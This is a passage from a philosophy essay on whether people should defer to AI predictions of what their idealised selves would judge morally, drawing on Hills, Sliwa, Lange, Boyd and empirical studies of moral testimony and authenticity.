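That assumption has some support. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that people criticise others for judging out of ignorance, confusion or bias, even when they fail to hold themselves to the same standard. They also argue that an ideal observer should know what is morally wrong "if anyone does". If Eleanor fears that a better-informed and less biased version of herself would be hopeless at ethics, she has little reason to trust her present judgement.

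These arguments make it plausible that Eleanor's idealised self is more reliable than she is, but they do not show that r is anywhere near 0.9. A small advantage in r would not make up for the errors that the predictor adds.

### What tests of moral competence measure

Few users could check a predictor themselves, so most would have to rely on other people's tests. Researchers have published many tests of how well language models handle moral questions, but they did not design them to estimate p or r. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025. All but one assessed models' verdicts on moral cases, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts.

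A high score on such a test shows that the model often agrees with the people who supplied the answers. Those people are not Eleanor, let alone an improved Eleanor, and they may be wrong. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so no set of answers could serve as the truth. They would prefer to test whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

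If Snoswell and colleagues are right, the reliability formula also applies to fewer questions than it appears to, because it requires a question to have one correct answer. Where both answers are reasonable, the report could pass every test they propose and still give Eleanor little reason to give up the opposite view.

Matching verdicts also don't show how the model arrives at them. The UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others, which distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces those outputs based on morally relevant considerations.

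Performance alone, which here means naming the patient the surgeon would choose without appreciating why, may be enough for a predictor in cases like those in its tests. But suppose that in the surgeon's past cases, the patients with dependants had usually waited longest. One system predicts her choices from dependants and another from waiting time, and both match her record equally well. They will give different answers when a childless patient who has waited for years competes with a parent who joined the list last month. There is no record of idealised judgements to match, so someone who trusts a prediction of them is trusting that the system has identified the right considerations. May and his co-authors call competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", and organ allocation is among the uses that concern them.

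Competence is hard to test because language models' training data contains so many moral exam questions with commentary. Their answers can also depend on irrelevant details. In one case that the *Nature* paper cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions when researchers asked for a brief open-ended reply instead of a multiple-choice answer. May and his co-authors therefore want new questions that vary both morally relevant and morally irrelevant features. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A hospital could test the surgeon's AI this way, checking that its choice stays the same when a patient's surname changes and responds to a change in life expectancy roughly as the surgeon's would.

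Most existing tests also tell the model which features matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) identifies reliance on prepackaged scenarios as one of three significant shortcomings in earlier work. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper in which models had to pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether models could identify when they needed more information. In their view, researchers who use prepackaged cases do 99 per cent of the work for the model and grade it on the remaining 1 per cent.

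The kidney surveys have this format too. In a real case, the decisive fact might be a line in a nurse's notes saying that patient A's brother has offered to give him a kidney next month. A system with a perfect score on the surveys could miss it.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. It found that neither benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and science nor scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, predicted how well models reasoned about moral questions. The rapid progress of language models in those fields is therefore weak evidence that they have become better moral advisers. The paper also found that models favour certain moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism. This is a particular danger for a predictor built on a language model, which may fill gaps in the evidence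 about a person with its own leanings. If Eleanor has written little about animals, it may attribute to her idealised self a calculation of pleasures and pains that she would never accept.

Asking for reasons does not remove the danger. None of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models' stated justifications produced their verdicts. There is also no agreed overall measure of moral competence. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that different tests define it differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

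### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Suppose the surgeon somehow had good evidence that the report was right 78 per cent of the time and she was right 70 per cent of the time. She could set aside her own reasons and adopt the AI's verdict, or she could treat the verdict as one more reason. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares these policies for expert fields such as medicine and finance. He calls the first AI preemptionism and defends a version of the second.

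The main argument for preemptionism is based on track records. If a source reliably outperforms someone, she will be right most often by adopting its answers rather than compromising between them and her own opinion. The kidney figures support this when the surgeon knows only the two verdicts. The report is more likely to be right whenever it disagrees with her, so weighing the verdicts never gives her a reason to overrule it. If she overruled it in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right only 74 per cent of the time.

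She does better if she can tell when to overrule the report. Suppose that in 40 of 1,000 cases she disagrees with it because she knows something the system did not, such as the brother's offer, and she is right in 30 of them. If she overruled the report only in those 40 cases, she would be right 80 per cent of the time.

Lange's objections to preemptionism are mostly about whether people can notice such cases. An AI's general success may lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know. The AI also shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them to a mistake. And a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without learning which features produced it gives up her own reasons without gaining new ones.

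Lange proposes that a user should withhold or reconsider deference when the question falls outside the field in which the AI has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise she should defer. His policy and preemptionism therefore recommend the same choice in routine cases, but they differ over how alert the user should be to exceptions.

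For the surgeon this is sensible advice, provided the system shows which features it used. If it displays only "B", she cannot tell whether it had the information about A's brother. Eleanor's case meets at least two of Lange's conditions for withholding deference. Nobody has validated the system on her question, and people at least as reliable as her predictor disagree about the answer. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify for deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

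Lange's approach needs one adjustment for a personal predictor. The user should add to the report only what the system lacked or got wrong. Suppose the surgeon favours A because he has two dependants, and the system has already counted them at the weight she usually gives them. If she now sets that reason against the report, she counts the dependants twice. Double counting is less of a problem with an adviser who knows nothing of her values.

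### Revising a judgement without forming one

Even on Lange's view, the surgeon may come to believe that B should have the kidney because the AI predicts that she would say so. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore the stricter position that it is never reasonable to form a moral judgement on the basis of moral testimony, but sometimes reasonable to revise one.

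Testimony can be first-order evidence, which bears directly on the question, or higher-order evidence, which bears on whether someone has responded well to the evidence she already has. Lee and colleagues imagine a diner who quickly calculates her share of a bill as £17.88 and then learns that the other nine diners, who are equally good at arithmetic, all make it £17.99. She should become less confident, because she has probably made a mistake. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is permissible might become less sure on learning that an equally thoughtful friend has considered the same facts and thinks it wrong.

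Lee and colleagues use "revising" to mean becoming more or less confident, or suspending judgement, rather than adopting the other person's view. They argue that common objections to moral testimony apply to judgements that people form without the appropriate feelings or understanding, and that someone who merely becomes less sure has not formed a new judgement. Fritz similarly argues that the most plausible kinds of pessimism about moral testimony count against adopting the other person's belief, but not against becoming less confident or suspending judgement.

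A prediction of an idealised judgement works well as higher-order evidence. If the AI predicts that a rested, informed and unbiased surgeon would choose B, the actual surgeon has evidence that tiredness, ignorance or bias has affected her choice of A. Lee and colleagues compare this to learning that you made a moral judgement while on an undetectable drug that impairs reasoning. Few people would object to losing confidence in a judgement after learning that. Lee and colleagues also note that extra testimony adds little if it is not independent, so the surgeon would gain little from a second predictor trained on the same choices.

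Eleanor is in a different position because she had not thought the question through before she asked. She has no judgement to revise, and on the strict view she is not allowed to take one from the AI. She would have to reach her own judgement first and then use the prediction to check it.

Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest a further restriction that applies only to moral testimony. Sally and Bertie are equally reliable judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats only steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues think that Bertie's word should count for less, perhaps because the aim of moral inquiry is for people to act rightly together as well as to judge correctly. They acknowledge that not everyone shares this reaction. As evidence, Bertie's word is as good as Sally's, because they are equally reliable. The problem doesn't arise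 for a predictor, because it has no conduct of its own to compare with its verdicts.

The distinction between forming a judgement and revising one is harder to maintain when a question has only two answers. Suppose that the surgeon is 70 per cent confident in A, the AI predicts B, and their errors are shared as in the table. Her confidence in A should fall to 28 per cent. She has only revised an existing judgement downwards, but she is now 72 per cent confident that B should come first. Lee and colleagues could reply that being 72 per cent confident is not the same as believing, and that she may still suspend judgement. But she has to choose a patient, and it would be perverse to give the kidney to the one who she thinks probably has the weaker claim. She will give it to B because of the report, and in doing so she defers in what she does, even if she never forms the belief.

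## The objection from moral understanding

Suppose the AI correctly reports that Eleanor's idealised self would judge eating meat to be wrong, that this judgement is true, and that Eleanor gives up meat because of the report. Hills would still object, because Eleanor doesn't understand *why* eating meat is wrong.

### Hills's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
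2. To act for those reasons, she must understand why the action is right.
3. Testimony does not normally pass on this understanding.
4. Therefore, when someone does the right thing only because of testimony, her action normally lacks moral worth.

Hills explains the first premise with Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers. Both give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills then imagines someone who gives the correct change only because another person said it was right. His motives may be good, but the reasons that make the action right played no part in his choice. Eleanor is in the same position when she gives up meat.

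For the second premise, Hills defines understanding by what a person can do. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that eating meat is wrong because it causes animals great suffering for the sake of a minor pleasure. To understand this, Eleanor must believe that eating meat is wrong and that the suffering is the reason. In the right sort of circumstances, she must also be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong;
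- explain it in her own words;
- conclude from the facts about suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong;
- draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for example about fur;
- give the suffering as the reason when she hears only that eating meat is wrong;
- give the right reason for a similar claim, for example that wearing fur is wrong.

A bare verdict gives Eleanor the conclusion without the reason. She could perhaps follow an explanation if someone gave her one, but the verdict does not enable her to do anything else on the list.

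This becomes a practical problem when a friend serves prawns and mussels. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, Eleanor should probably refuse the prawns, but the mussels may be fine, since there is much less evidence that mussels feel pain. If eating meat is wrong because farming damages the environment, she needs to know how the shellfish were farmed. If it is wrong to kill any animal for food, she should refuse both. The verdict about meat is compatible with all three explanations, so she can't work out from it whether to eat the shellfish.

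She could ask the AI about shellfish too. One of Hills's reasons for valuing understanding is that it helps people judge new cases correctly, and a predictor on Eleanor's phone could give her much of that help. But she would have to notice that there was something to ask. If she knows that suffering is the problem, she may wonder about a leather sofa or the gelatine in a packet of sweets. She may never think to ask about the sofa if she knows only that eating meat is wrong. Hills contrasts a person who is her own moral compass with one who merely has "access to a moral compass" (quoted in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*). Eleanor is in the second position, and she may not know when to consult the AI.

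Hills supports the third premise by comparing understanding to know-how. People rarely learn to swim or ride a bicycle just by listening to an explanation, and she thinks moral understanding takes practice too. She allows that Eleanor may have moral knowledge, since in Hills's view a person can know a moral claim without having access to the reasons for it.

Sullivan, in *Understanding*, rejects the comparison with know-how. She argues that constructing explanations and drawing conclusions require the same kind of cognitive abilities as ordinary factual knowledge, rather than practical abilities like swimming. If she is right, people might gain more understanding from a good explanation than Hills allows, but they still would not gain it from a bare verdict, which contains no explanation.

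### Sliwa on advice and moral worth

Sliwa objects that people often take moral advice and are right to do so. One of her examples is Anna, a journalist about to travel to a conflict zone. If Anna tells her family where she is going, they will be extremely worried, but if she evades their questions, she may be lying to them. She cannot decide, so she asks a friend whose judgement she trusts.

Hills distinguishes deference from taking advice, which in her sense means examining what one has heard and accepting or rejecting it on its merits. Sliwa replies that this can be the wrong thing to do. If a person asks for advice because she suspects she is biased, further reflection gives the bias another chance to influence her. The surgeon who likes patient A could easily think of new reasons to prefer him after the AI has named B. Sliwa adds that recognising unfairness may be a skill, like reading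 X-rays, so a beginner does well to rely on someone more experienced and may learn from doing so.

This is a good defence of Anna and the surgeon, but it is less convincing for Eleanor. Anna already knows what counts for and against telling her family the truth, and needs help only with weighing those considerations. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) uses Anna's case to argue that people can understand how particular considerations bear on a choice even when they draw the wrong conclusion. If a friend advises Anna to tell the truth, Anna can do it partly because she sees what is wrong with lying. Eleanor knows only that eating meat raises moral issues, so even after deferring, she understands less about her question than Anna did before asking for advice.

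Sliwa also denies that relying on moral testimony prevents an action from having moral worth. Someone who seeks reliable advice because she wants to do the right thing acts well in seeking it. If her later action lacks full moral worth, that is because of the ignorance she had before she asked. Sliwa finds it odd to worry about this, just as it would be odd to ask whether a weak swimmer who called to a friend to jump in and save a child deserves full credit for the rescue.

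In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Sliwa argues that an action has moral worth if the person knows it is right and does it out of concern for doing what is right. This account doesn't require understanding, so Eleanor can meet both conditions if the AI gives her moral knowledge. *Praise without Perfection* argues that accounts like Hills's, which base moral worth on the reasons that make an action right, face a dilemma. Depending on the version, they must either deny praise to people who seek and follow moral advice or attribute moral worth to some wrong actions by unsavoury characters.

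Sinhababu (2024), in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, thinks that even knowledge is too demanding a requirement for moral worth. In his example, two people text moral questions to a rabbi. The first gets an answer from the rabbi, and the second gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and is right by chance. Only the first gains knowledge, but Sinhababu sees no difference in the moral worth of their actions.

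A predictor's error could cancel out an error by Eleanor's idealised self, making its report right by accident and putting Eleanor in the second person's position. She could not distinguish this report from the others, so it would be strange if she deserved less credit for acting on it, and Sinhababu seems to be right about this.

Julia Markovits uses a medical comparison to argue that actions based on testimony can have moral worth. A doctor's advice to take a medicine gives the patient a good reason to take it. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish what the doctor does from what the patient does. The doctor responds to evidence about the medicine, while the patient responds only to the doctor.

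Hills's distinction is worth preserving. Eleanor deserves credit for wanting to do the right thing and for giving up food she enjoys. But if the AI had reported that her idealised self saw nothing wrong with meat, she would have kept eating it with an equally clear conscience. Someone who gives up meat because of what happens to animals is responding to the animals themselves, and we can admire that person more without denying that Eleanor's action has some moral worth.

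How much a person should risk for this extra credit is a separate question. Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, grant that it may be better to do the right thing with understanding than without it, but point out that either is better than doing the wrong thing. Refusing reliable testimony makes a person more likely to do wrong, and other people usually suffer the harm. With the invented figures used earlier, the surgeon would give the kidney to the wrong patient in 8 more cases out of 100 by refusing to rely on the report. Reisner and Van Weelden also find it odd to pursue understanding by avoiding a good source of true beliefs, since nobody can understand why a claim is true without believing it.

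Hills's own position is more moderate than this criticism suggests. She compares the problem to that of an intemperate person wondering whether to have just one glass of wine, as a temperate person would. Some people can stop at one glass and should try to, while others would fail and shouldn't try. Similarly, some people should exercise their own moral judgement, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognise it, and so has good reason to trust the women who point it out.

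The surgeon has a similar reason to rely on the AI at 3 a.m., and little to regret if she does. Eleanor has time to read and think, so the objection is stronger in her case if deferring would lead her to stop doing either.

### Starting from the answer

But deferring needn't lead Eleanor to stop looking for reasons. If she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, she loses no understanding by learning that it is. If she does understand, a report that agrees with her might protect her understanding from passing doubts. Knowing the answer may also help her find the reasons, as a student may find a proof more easily once she knows that the theorem is true. On this view, Hills's argument shows that Eleanor shouldn't settle for a verdict alone, but it doesn't rule out accepting one.

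The reply is correct that accepting a verdict does not prevent anyone from understanding it. But accepting it may make people less likely to try to understand it, and Sliwa's own defence of advice gives some reason to expect this. She says that advice is useful because it is "a means to put an end to one's reflections". The surgeon needs to stop reflecting that night, and she can start again the next day. Eleanor does not need to stop, and if she uses the report to end her reflections, she is unlikely to come to understand its verdict.

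Looking for reasons when one already has the answer is also risky. Eleanor can easily find arguments against eating meat, and she may choose the one she likes best. If the real reason is suffering but she settles on the environment, she will be able to explain her diet fluently and still go wrong about shellfish. Unlike a student, who can check each step of a proof, Eleanor can check only that her argument leads to the AI's verdict, and several other arguments lead to it too.

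Eleanor could do better by testing herself before asking the AI about mussels, leather or eggs. She could use her explanation to work out what her idealised self would say. If the AI disagreed, she would have a reason to re-examine the explanation, although the AI might be wrong. These exercises would give her the kind of practice that Hills thinks understanding requires. In later work, Hills distinguishes teaching by transmission, which produces second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which produces first-hand knowledge. If an AI set Eleanor such exercises, its teaching would be closer to propagation.

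### Boyd on testimony that conveys understanding

In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd rejects Hills's third premise. He argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative, meaning that what the listener already grasps contributes significantly to what she learns. When testimony is predominantly deferential, the speaker contributes nearly everything.

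In one of Boyd's examples, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. He orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, and his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't, because they are really smart. He can combine her remark with reasons he already has, so he immediately understands why he should not eat cuttlefish.

Boyd argues that Audrey made a moral claim as well as supplying a fact about cuttlefish, so Sascha did not work out the moral conclusion entirely by himself. On Boyd's view, Sascha's understanding depends partly on her justification for that claim. He makes the same point about a child called Sarah, who knows that it is wrong to hit her sister because it hurts but has not considered her brother's pain. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd thinks that if Sarah later stopped trusting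 her mother's moral advice, she would lose her understanding. He contrasts her with a logic student who finds a proof after a hint from her professor. The student would still understand the proof if she stopped trusting the professor, so the hint only caused her understanding.

Boyd's claim about Sarah is doubtful. Once she realises that hitting hurts her brother too, she no longer needs her mother's word, just as the student no longer needs the professor's. Sascha still depends on Audrey, but only for the fact that cuttlefish are intelligent. In both examples, the listener already has the moral understanding, and the testimony shows where it applies.

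Even so, Sascha and Sarah come to understand something new, and a predictor could be unusually good at helping people do this. A stranger doesn't know whether Eleanor cares most about intelligence, pain or the climate, but an AI that has read years of her messages about her dog could point out that pigs feel pain too. The AI would have to include that remark in its report. Boyd's account covers testimony that an act is wrong *because* of something, so a verdict alone doesn't qualify. The account also requires Eleanor to have suitable reasons already, and therefore fits derivative deference better than foundational deference.

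### Understanding that belongs to a hypothetical person

If the idealisation has worked, Eleanor's idealised self understands why eating meat is wrong. Since that self is a version of Eleanor, one might think Eleanor gets some of the benefit of this understanding.

A thought experiment from Reisner and Van Weelden helps to test this idea. Gillian runs aground on an island at war and has to make difficult moral decisions with no time to reflect. She has three e-readers that can display moral beliefs on her glasses. Two contain the beliefs of moral experts. According to its brochure, the other contains the beliefs that Gillian would reach if she had more time to deliberate. It turns out to be a case for a pill, which would speed up her reasoning so that she could reach those beliefs herself. Reisner and Van Weelden suggest that pessimists would object to a list of these beliefs but not to the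 pill, although either would leave her with the same beliefs. (They themselves think that she has better reason to take an expert's e-reader, because the experts are more often right.)

The pill would take Gillian through the reasoning, while the list would give her only the conclusions. A predictor that reports a verdict without reasons is like the list. Eleanor's idealised self would grasp the reasons, but Eleanor cannot act on them without grasping them herself.

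Her friend, by contrast, may understand why eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor can ask her to explain. Eleanor cannot question her idealised self, and the system that makes the prediction may contain nothing like that self's understanding. The kidney formula, for instance, contains no account of why years of life matter. A predictor could therefore output a correct moral verdict when no actual person understands why it is correct.

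The surgeon is better placed than Eleanor. When she is rested, she understands why life expectancy and dependants matter, and the system learned its weights from choices she made with that understanding. Relying on it at 3 a.m. is like following a checklist she wrote when she was rested. Her action still doesn't meet Hills's condition if she can't grasp the reasons at the time. But she has acted on those reasons before, and the next afternoon she can read the charts and see why B came first. If Eleanor's idealised self came to care about animals only by spending months in slaughterhouses, the actual Eleanor has no such earlier understanding.

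### Verdicts, features and reasons

The report's contents also affect how much understanding a person can get from it. The examples below are invented, and the surgeon's figures come from the kidney formula.

| Type of report | What the surgeon sees | What Eleanor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | B | You would judge that eating meat is wrong |
| Verdict with features | B. Years of life: 0.64 for B. Dependants: 0.60 for A. Your liking for A: removed | The same verdict, based mainly on your posts about your dog, your refusal to buy eggs from caged hens, and your age |
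| Idealised reasons | B's eight extra years of life matter slightly more than the needs of A's two extra dependants | You object to hurting dogs for pleasure, and you would find no difference that justifies hurting pigs for it |

The features help the surgeon a good deal. She can see from them that the choice was close, and they might remind her of something the system left out. She will probably recognise them as reasons, because the designers asked people which features should matter. She already knows why eight years of life are important, so the report can be cooperative in Boyd's sense.

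Eleanor's features are less helpful because they are facts about her. Her age may help the system predict her judgement if younger people more often turn against meat, but being 29 is not a reason to stop eating it. Her refusal to buy certain eggs is evidence that she cares about hens, but it doesn't make eating hens wrong.

Even a feature of the case can predict a judgement without revealing the reason for it. Suppose that the surgeon usually gives lower priority to patients who used to drink heavily. She may fear that they will damage the new kidney, or think that they deserve it less. The system could give drinking the same negative weight in either case. Now suppose that she meets a former drinker whose history makes no difference to his chances. She should ignore the drinking if her concern was medical, but she cannot tell from the weight whether it was, so she is in the same difficulty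 as Eleanor with the shellfish.

The idealised reasons come closest to what Hills requires, but Eleanor still has to be able to use them. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, but he doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw considers this a failure of understanding as well as of motivation. Similarly, Eleanor might be able to explain the argument about dogs and pigs but give it no weight when she orders dinner.

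A fluent explanation may also have little to do with how the system reached its verdict. One program might calculate a score from Eleanor's writing, and a language model might then write reasons to fit the result. If the model could write equally persuasive reasons for the opposite result, Eleanor would learn little about the calculation from the explanation. The same problem can arise when a single language model produces both the verdict and the reasons. The model generates text that plausibly follows what came before, so it can explain a verdict plausibly without describing how it reached it. Even reasons written before the verdict may have had little effect on it.

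Designers could test the connection by changing the facts that an explanation cites. If the AI says that Eleanor would object to eating meat because of the animals' pain, they could ask it what she would conclude about meat from animals that had never felt pain. An unchanged verdict would suggest that pain was not the decisive factor, although the prediction might also have rested on a second reason that was sufficient on its own.

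An explanation can misdescribe the system's calculation and still give Eleanor a good reason not to eat meat. If she can see for herself that the argument about dogs and pigs is sound, she understands why eating meat is wrong, wherever the argument came from. The logic student likewise understands her proof even if the professor was not paying attention. But if Eleanor understands the argument, she no longer needs the prediction, because the AI has given her an argument that she could have found in a book.

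It matters much more if she cannot judge the argument and accepts it because she trusts the AI. Boyd discusses an example from Andreas Mogensen in which a friend tells Danielle that a war is unjust and why, and Danielle trusts the friend on both points. Mogensen thinks this is no less problematic than trusting the friend only on the verdict. Jones and Schroeter (2014) are more optimistic, arguing that testimony can pass on moral reasons and that people can relate appropriately to reasons they learn second hand. If they are right, Eleanor may gain something from an explanation that she takes on trust. But she then needs the explanation to reflect what her idealised self would say, and its fluency is no evidence that it does.

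### When the reasons are out of reach

The actual person may sometimes be unable to follow their idealised self's reasons at all, as with Carlsmith's galaxy Joe. In a less extreme case, Eleanor's idealised self might have learned things in a slaughterhouse that she could not easily put into words.

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's account cannot explain why first-person experience is important for moral understanding. If Sliwa is right, an AI might help Eleanor more by suggesting that she visit a farm to gain that experience than by writing a longer explanation.

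If the reasons are too complex for Eleanor, a designer might simplify them. Suppose ten considerations bear on the question and she can grasp six. If those six count against eating meat overall, she can act on them with the kind of partial understanding that Dishaw attributes to Anna. But the six might favour eating meat overall, and the other four might reverse that result. An honest explanation of the six would then support the opposite of the verdict.

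The designer could avoid this result by leaving out some of the six or by inventing a simpler argument against meat. Eleanor might find that argument convincing, but it would not give her understanding in Hills's sense, which requires the right explanation. It would be better to tell her that the considerations she can follow favour eating meat, and that the verdict depends on others the system cannot explain to her.

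Hills's objection gives Eleanor little reason to reject a verdict whose reasons she cannot grasp, because rejecting it would give her no understanding. But she also has less reason to believe it than a verdict whose argument she can follow. She can look for flaws in the argument about dogs and pigs. To trust reasons she cannot grasp, she would need a track record, and nobody can compile one for judgements that no actual person is able to make. She also could not check the verdict afterwards, as the surgeon can by looking at the charts the next day.

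## The objections from autonomy, authenticity and virtue

Howell concludes that a lack of understanding can't fully explain what troubles pessimists, because some admirable people have little understanding. He describes Ursula, who has no moral theory and struggles to explain her actions. When asked for her reasons, she borrows them from people who are better at giving them. But she reliably does the right thing, has the right feelings and gives other people good advice. Howell thinks she has something that people who defer blindly seem to lack.

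Other pessimists have argued that deferring takes away a person's autonomy, leaves her with a belief that isn't truly hers, or bypasses her character. All three objections seem weaker when the AI predicts what Eleanor *herself* would judge, but this helps answer some of them much more than others.

### Autonomy

Julia Driver's 2006 paper on moral expertise is a standard reference for the autonomy objection. Fileva reads it as explaining that moral deference seems inappropriate because it is incompatible with autonomy, while Howell finds a different explanation in it, that it is hard to tell whether a moral adviser is trustworthy. Crisp claims, more cautiously, that relying on moral testimony may amount to a lack of *full* autonomy. He also accepts that a virtuous person will sometimes properly rely on other people's views, so he could approve of the surgeon following the AI at 3 a.m. and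 still think it would have been better, in one respect, if she had decided for herself.

Fileva separates autonomy in action from autonomy in forming beliefs. A private who obeys an order that he thinks is wrong gives up some autonomy in action, but he still judges the order for himself. Eleanor instead gives up some autonomy in forming beliefs. Nobody makes her stop eating meat, and she acts on what she believes, but she deferred to another source about what to believe. One could argue that deferring also damages her autonomy in action, as being manipulated into the belief would.

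Howell doubts that someone who defers to the AI loses any autonomy, because she freely chose to consult it and is free to act on its verdict or ignore it. She does depend on the AI, but everyone's thinking depends on outside influences, and if that destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. *Against intellectual autonomy* defends the related view that good thinking consists in thinking with others and responding intelligently to testimony, and that "intellectual autonomy" is at best a misleading name for this virtue.

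Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, denies that moral testimony poses any distinctive puzzle. He thinks that whether people may rely on it is as much a moral or political question as an epistemological one, and that the answer depends partly on contingent facts. Fileva cites him and Zagzebski for the claim that deference conflicts at most with *direct* autonomy, or working out the answer oneself. Someone who chooses her adviser still has indirect autonomy. For example, a parent who takes a sick child to a holistic healer instead of a physician leaves the treatment to the healer, but she is still responsible for the child's health.

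Fileva adds two replies to the objection from autonomy. First, people also give up direct autonomy when they defer about chemistry, and nobody minds, so those who raise the objection need to explain why morality is different. Second, people often rely on moral intuitions they can't explain, such as their different reactions to different versions of the trolley problem. Fileva thinks they are then deferring to their own intuitions, which is also only indirect autonomy.

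Her point about chemistry is good, but the comparison with intuitions is less convincing. A person's intuition about a trolley case is at least their own response to that case, and it may change when they notice something new about it. If Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong only because of the AI's report, nothing she notices about animals will affect the basis of her belief.

### Being governed by one's values and using one's judgement

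"Autonomy" can mean that a person's own values govern her life, or that she exercises her own judgement. A woman who tells her bank never to invest her savings in tobacco has the first kind of autonomy over her money, even if the bank's staff choose every investment. A man who thinks carefully about every purchase has the second kind, but he may have less of the first if his tastes came from advertisers.

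Giubilini and Savulescu argue that an artificial moral advisor would enhance its users' autonomy because it works from principles that the users supply. This is a good argument if autonomy means being governed by one's own values. If Eleanor cares about animals but doesn't know how farms treat them, her concern can't properly guide what she eats, and advice that corrects for her ignorance lets it do so. But she doesn't exercise more judgement by receiving the advice. She might if the advice led her to reflect on her principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu hope, but to the extent that she reaches her own conclusion, she is no longer deferring.

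A predictor can have the same advantage if the user accepts its corrections. If the surgeon wants to be fair, removing her liking for patient A is such a correction. But the predictor lacks this advantage if it disregards patients' dependants against her wishes, even though the screen still labels the result as her own judgement.

Lillehammer's political questions matter here. Who set the standard of idealisation? Can Eleanor inspect it, change it or leave? A friend also has values that influence her advice, but Eleanor knows the friend and can argue with her. If the company behind the AI revised its standard, the AI might give thousands of users a new account of what they would think on reflection, although their values had not changed.

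Calling the verdict Eleanor's own does not make her more autonomous in the sense of exercising judgement, because she has still not done the judging. Fileva uses Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, to illustrate what might be lost. Stevens spent his career trusting in the wisdom of his employer, Lord Darlington, whose path in life proved misguided. Darlington had at least chosen that path, whereas Stevens reflects, "I can't even say I made my own mistakes."

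Suppose eating meat is wrong, but the AI tells Eleanor that her idealised self would approve of it. If the AI mispredicted her idealised self, the error is in a statistical model. If it predicted correctly, the mistake is a moral one, but the person who makes it is hypothetical. Either way, Eleanor only trusted the report. If she had good grounds for that trust, she is better off than Stevens, but she could still make much the same complaint, that the mistake was not her own.

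The autonomy objection is weak in the surgeon's case, because she uses her own judgement on other nights and the values behind the verdict are mostly hers. It is stronger for Eleanor, who had time to judge for herself. Even so, a report based on her own values leaves her more autonomous than an equally bare verdict based on someone else's.

### Authenticity

In *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity* (2015), Mogensen criticises earlier explanations of what is wrong with moral deference and offers a new one based on the familiar ideal of being true to oneself, which he deliberately leaves imprecise. He cites psychological research suggesting that people regard someone's moral outlook as central to who she is. If people are right about this, a person who takes her moral beliefs from somebody else holds beliefs that fail to express who she is. Asking for directions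 to a stadium doesn't raise this problem, because the stadium's location has nothing to do with who she is.

But Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives philosophical scrutiny. If it doesn't, he has explained the unease about moral deference without justifying it, which helps the optimists. Fileva thinks authenticity has weight only once moral demands are met. If a man would be true to himself by being cruel, that gives him no reason to be cruel. She therefore argues that authenticity can't explain why people shouldn't defer systematically if that gave them the best chance of finding the moral truth.

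Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested whether people think about deference in this way. She gave each of 451 people in the United States one of two versions of Hills's story about Eleanor, who becomes a vegetarian after a trustworthy friend says that eating meat is wrong. In one version Eleanor simply believes the friend, and in the other she thinks the matter through first. Participants then rated on five-point scales how they felt about Eleanor and whether she was "being true to herself".

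They felt less positive about the Eleanor who deferred, rating her 2.86 on average, compared with 3.60 for the one who thought it through. The gap was wider when they rated how true she was to herself, at 2.50 compared with 3.82. Using a mediation analysis, Brick estimated that these authenticity ratings accounted for 0.53 of a 0.72-point effect on people's feelings, or about three quarters.

Her other study added a non-moral question. Some participants read that Eleanor did not know how to cook meat well, and that a friend told her it cooks best on a searing pan. Eleanor either took the friend's word or looked into it herself. The study included 893 people who had passed a comprehension check, and it used seven-point scales with 4 as the midpoint.

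| What Eleanor does | Feelings about her | Being true to herself |
|---|---|---|
| Defers about whether eating meat is wrong | 4.11 | 3.59 |
| Thinks it through herself | 4.81 | 5.09 |
| Defers about how to cook meat | 4.94 | 4.85 |
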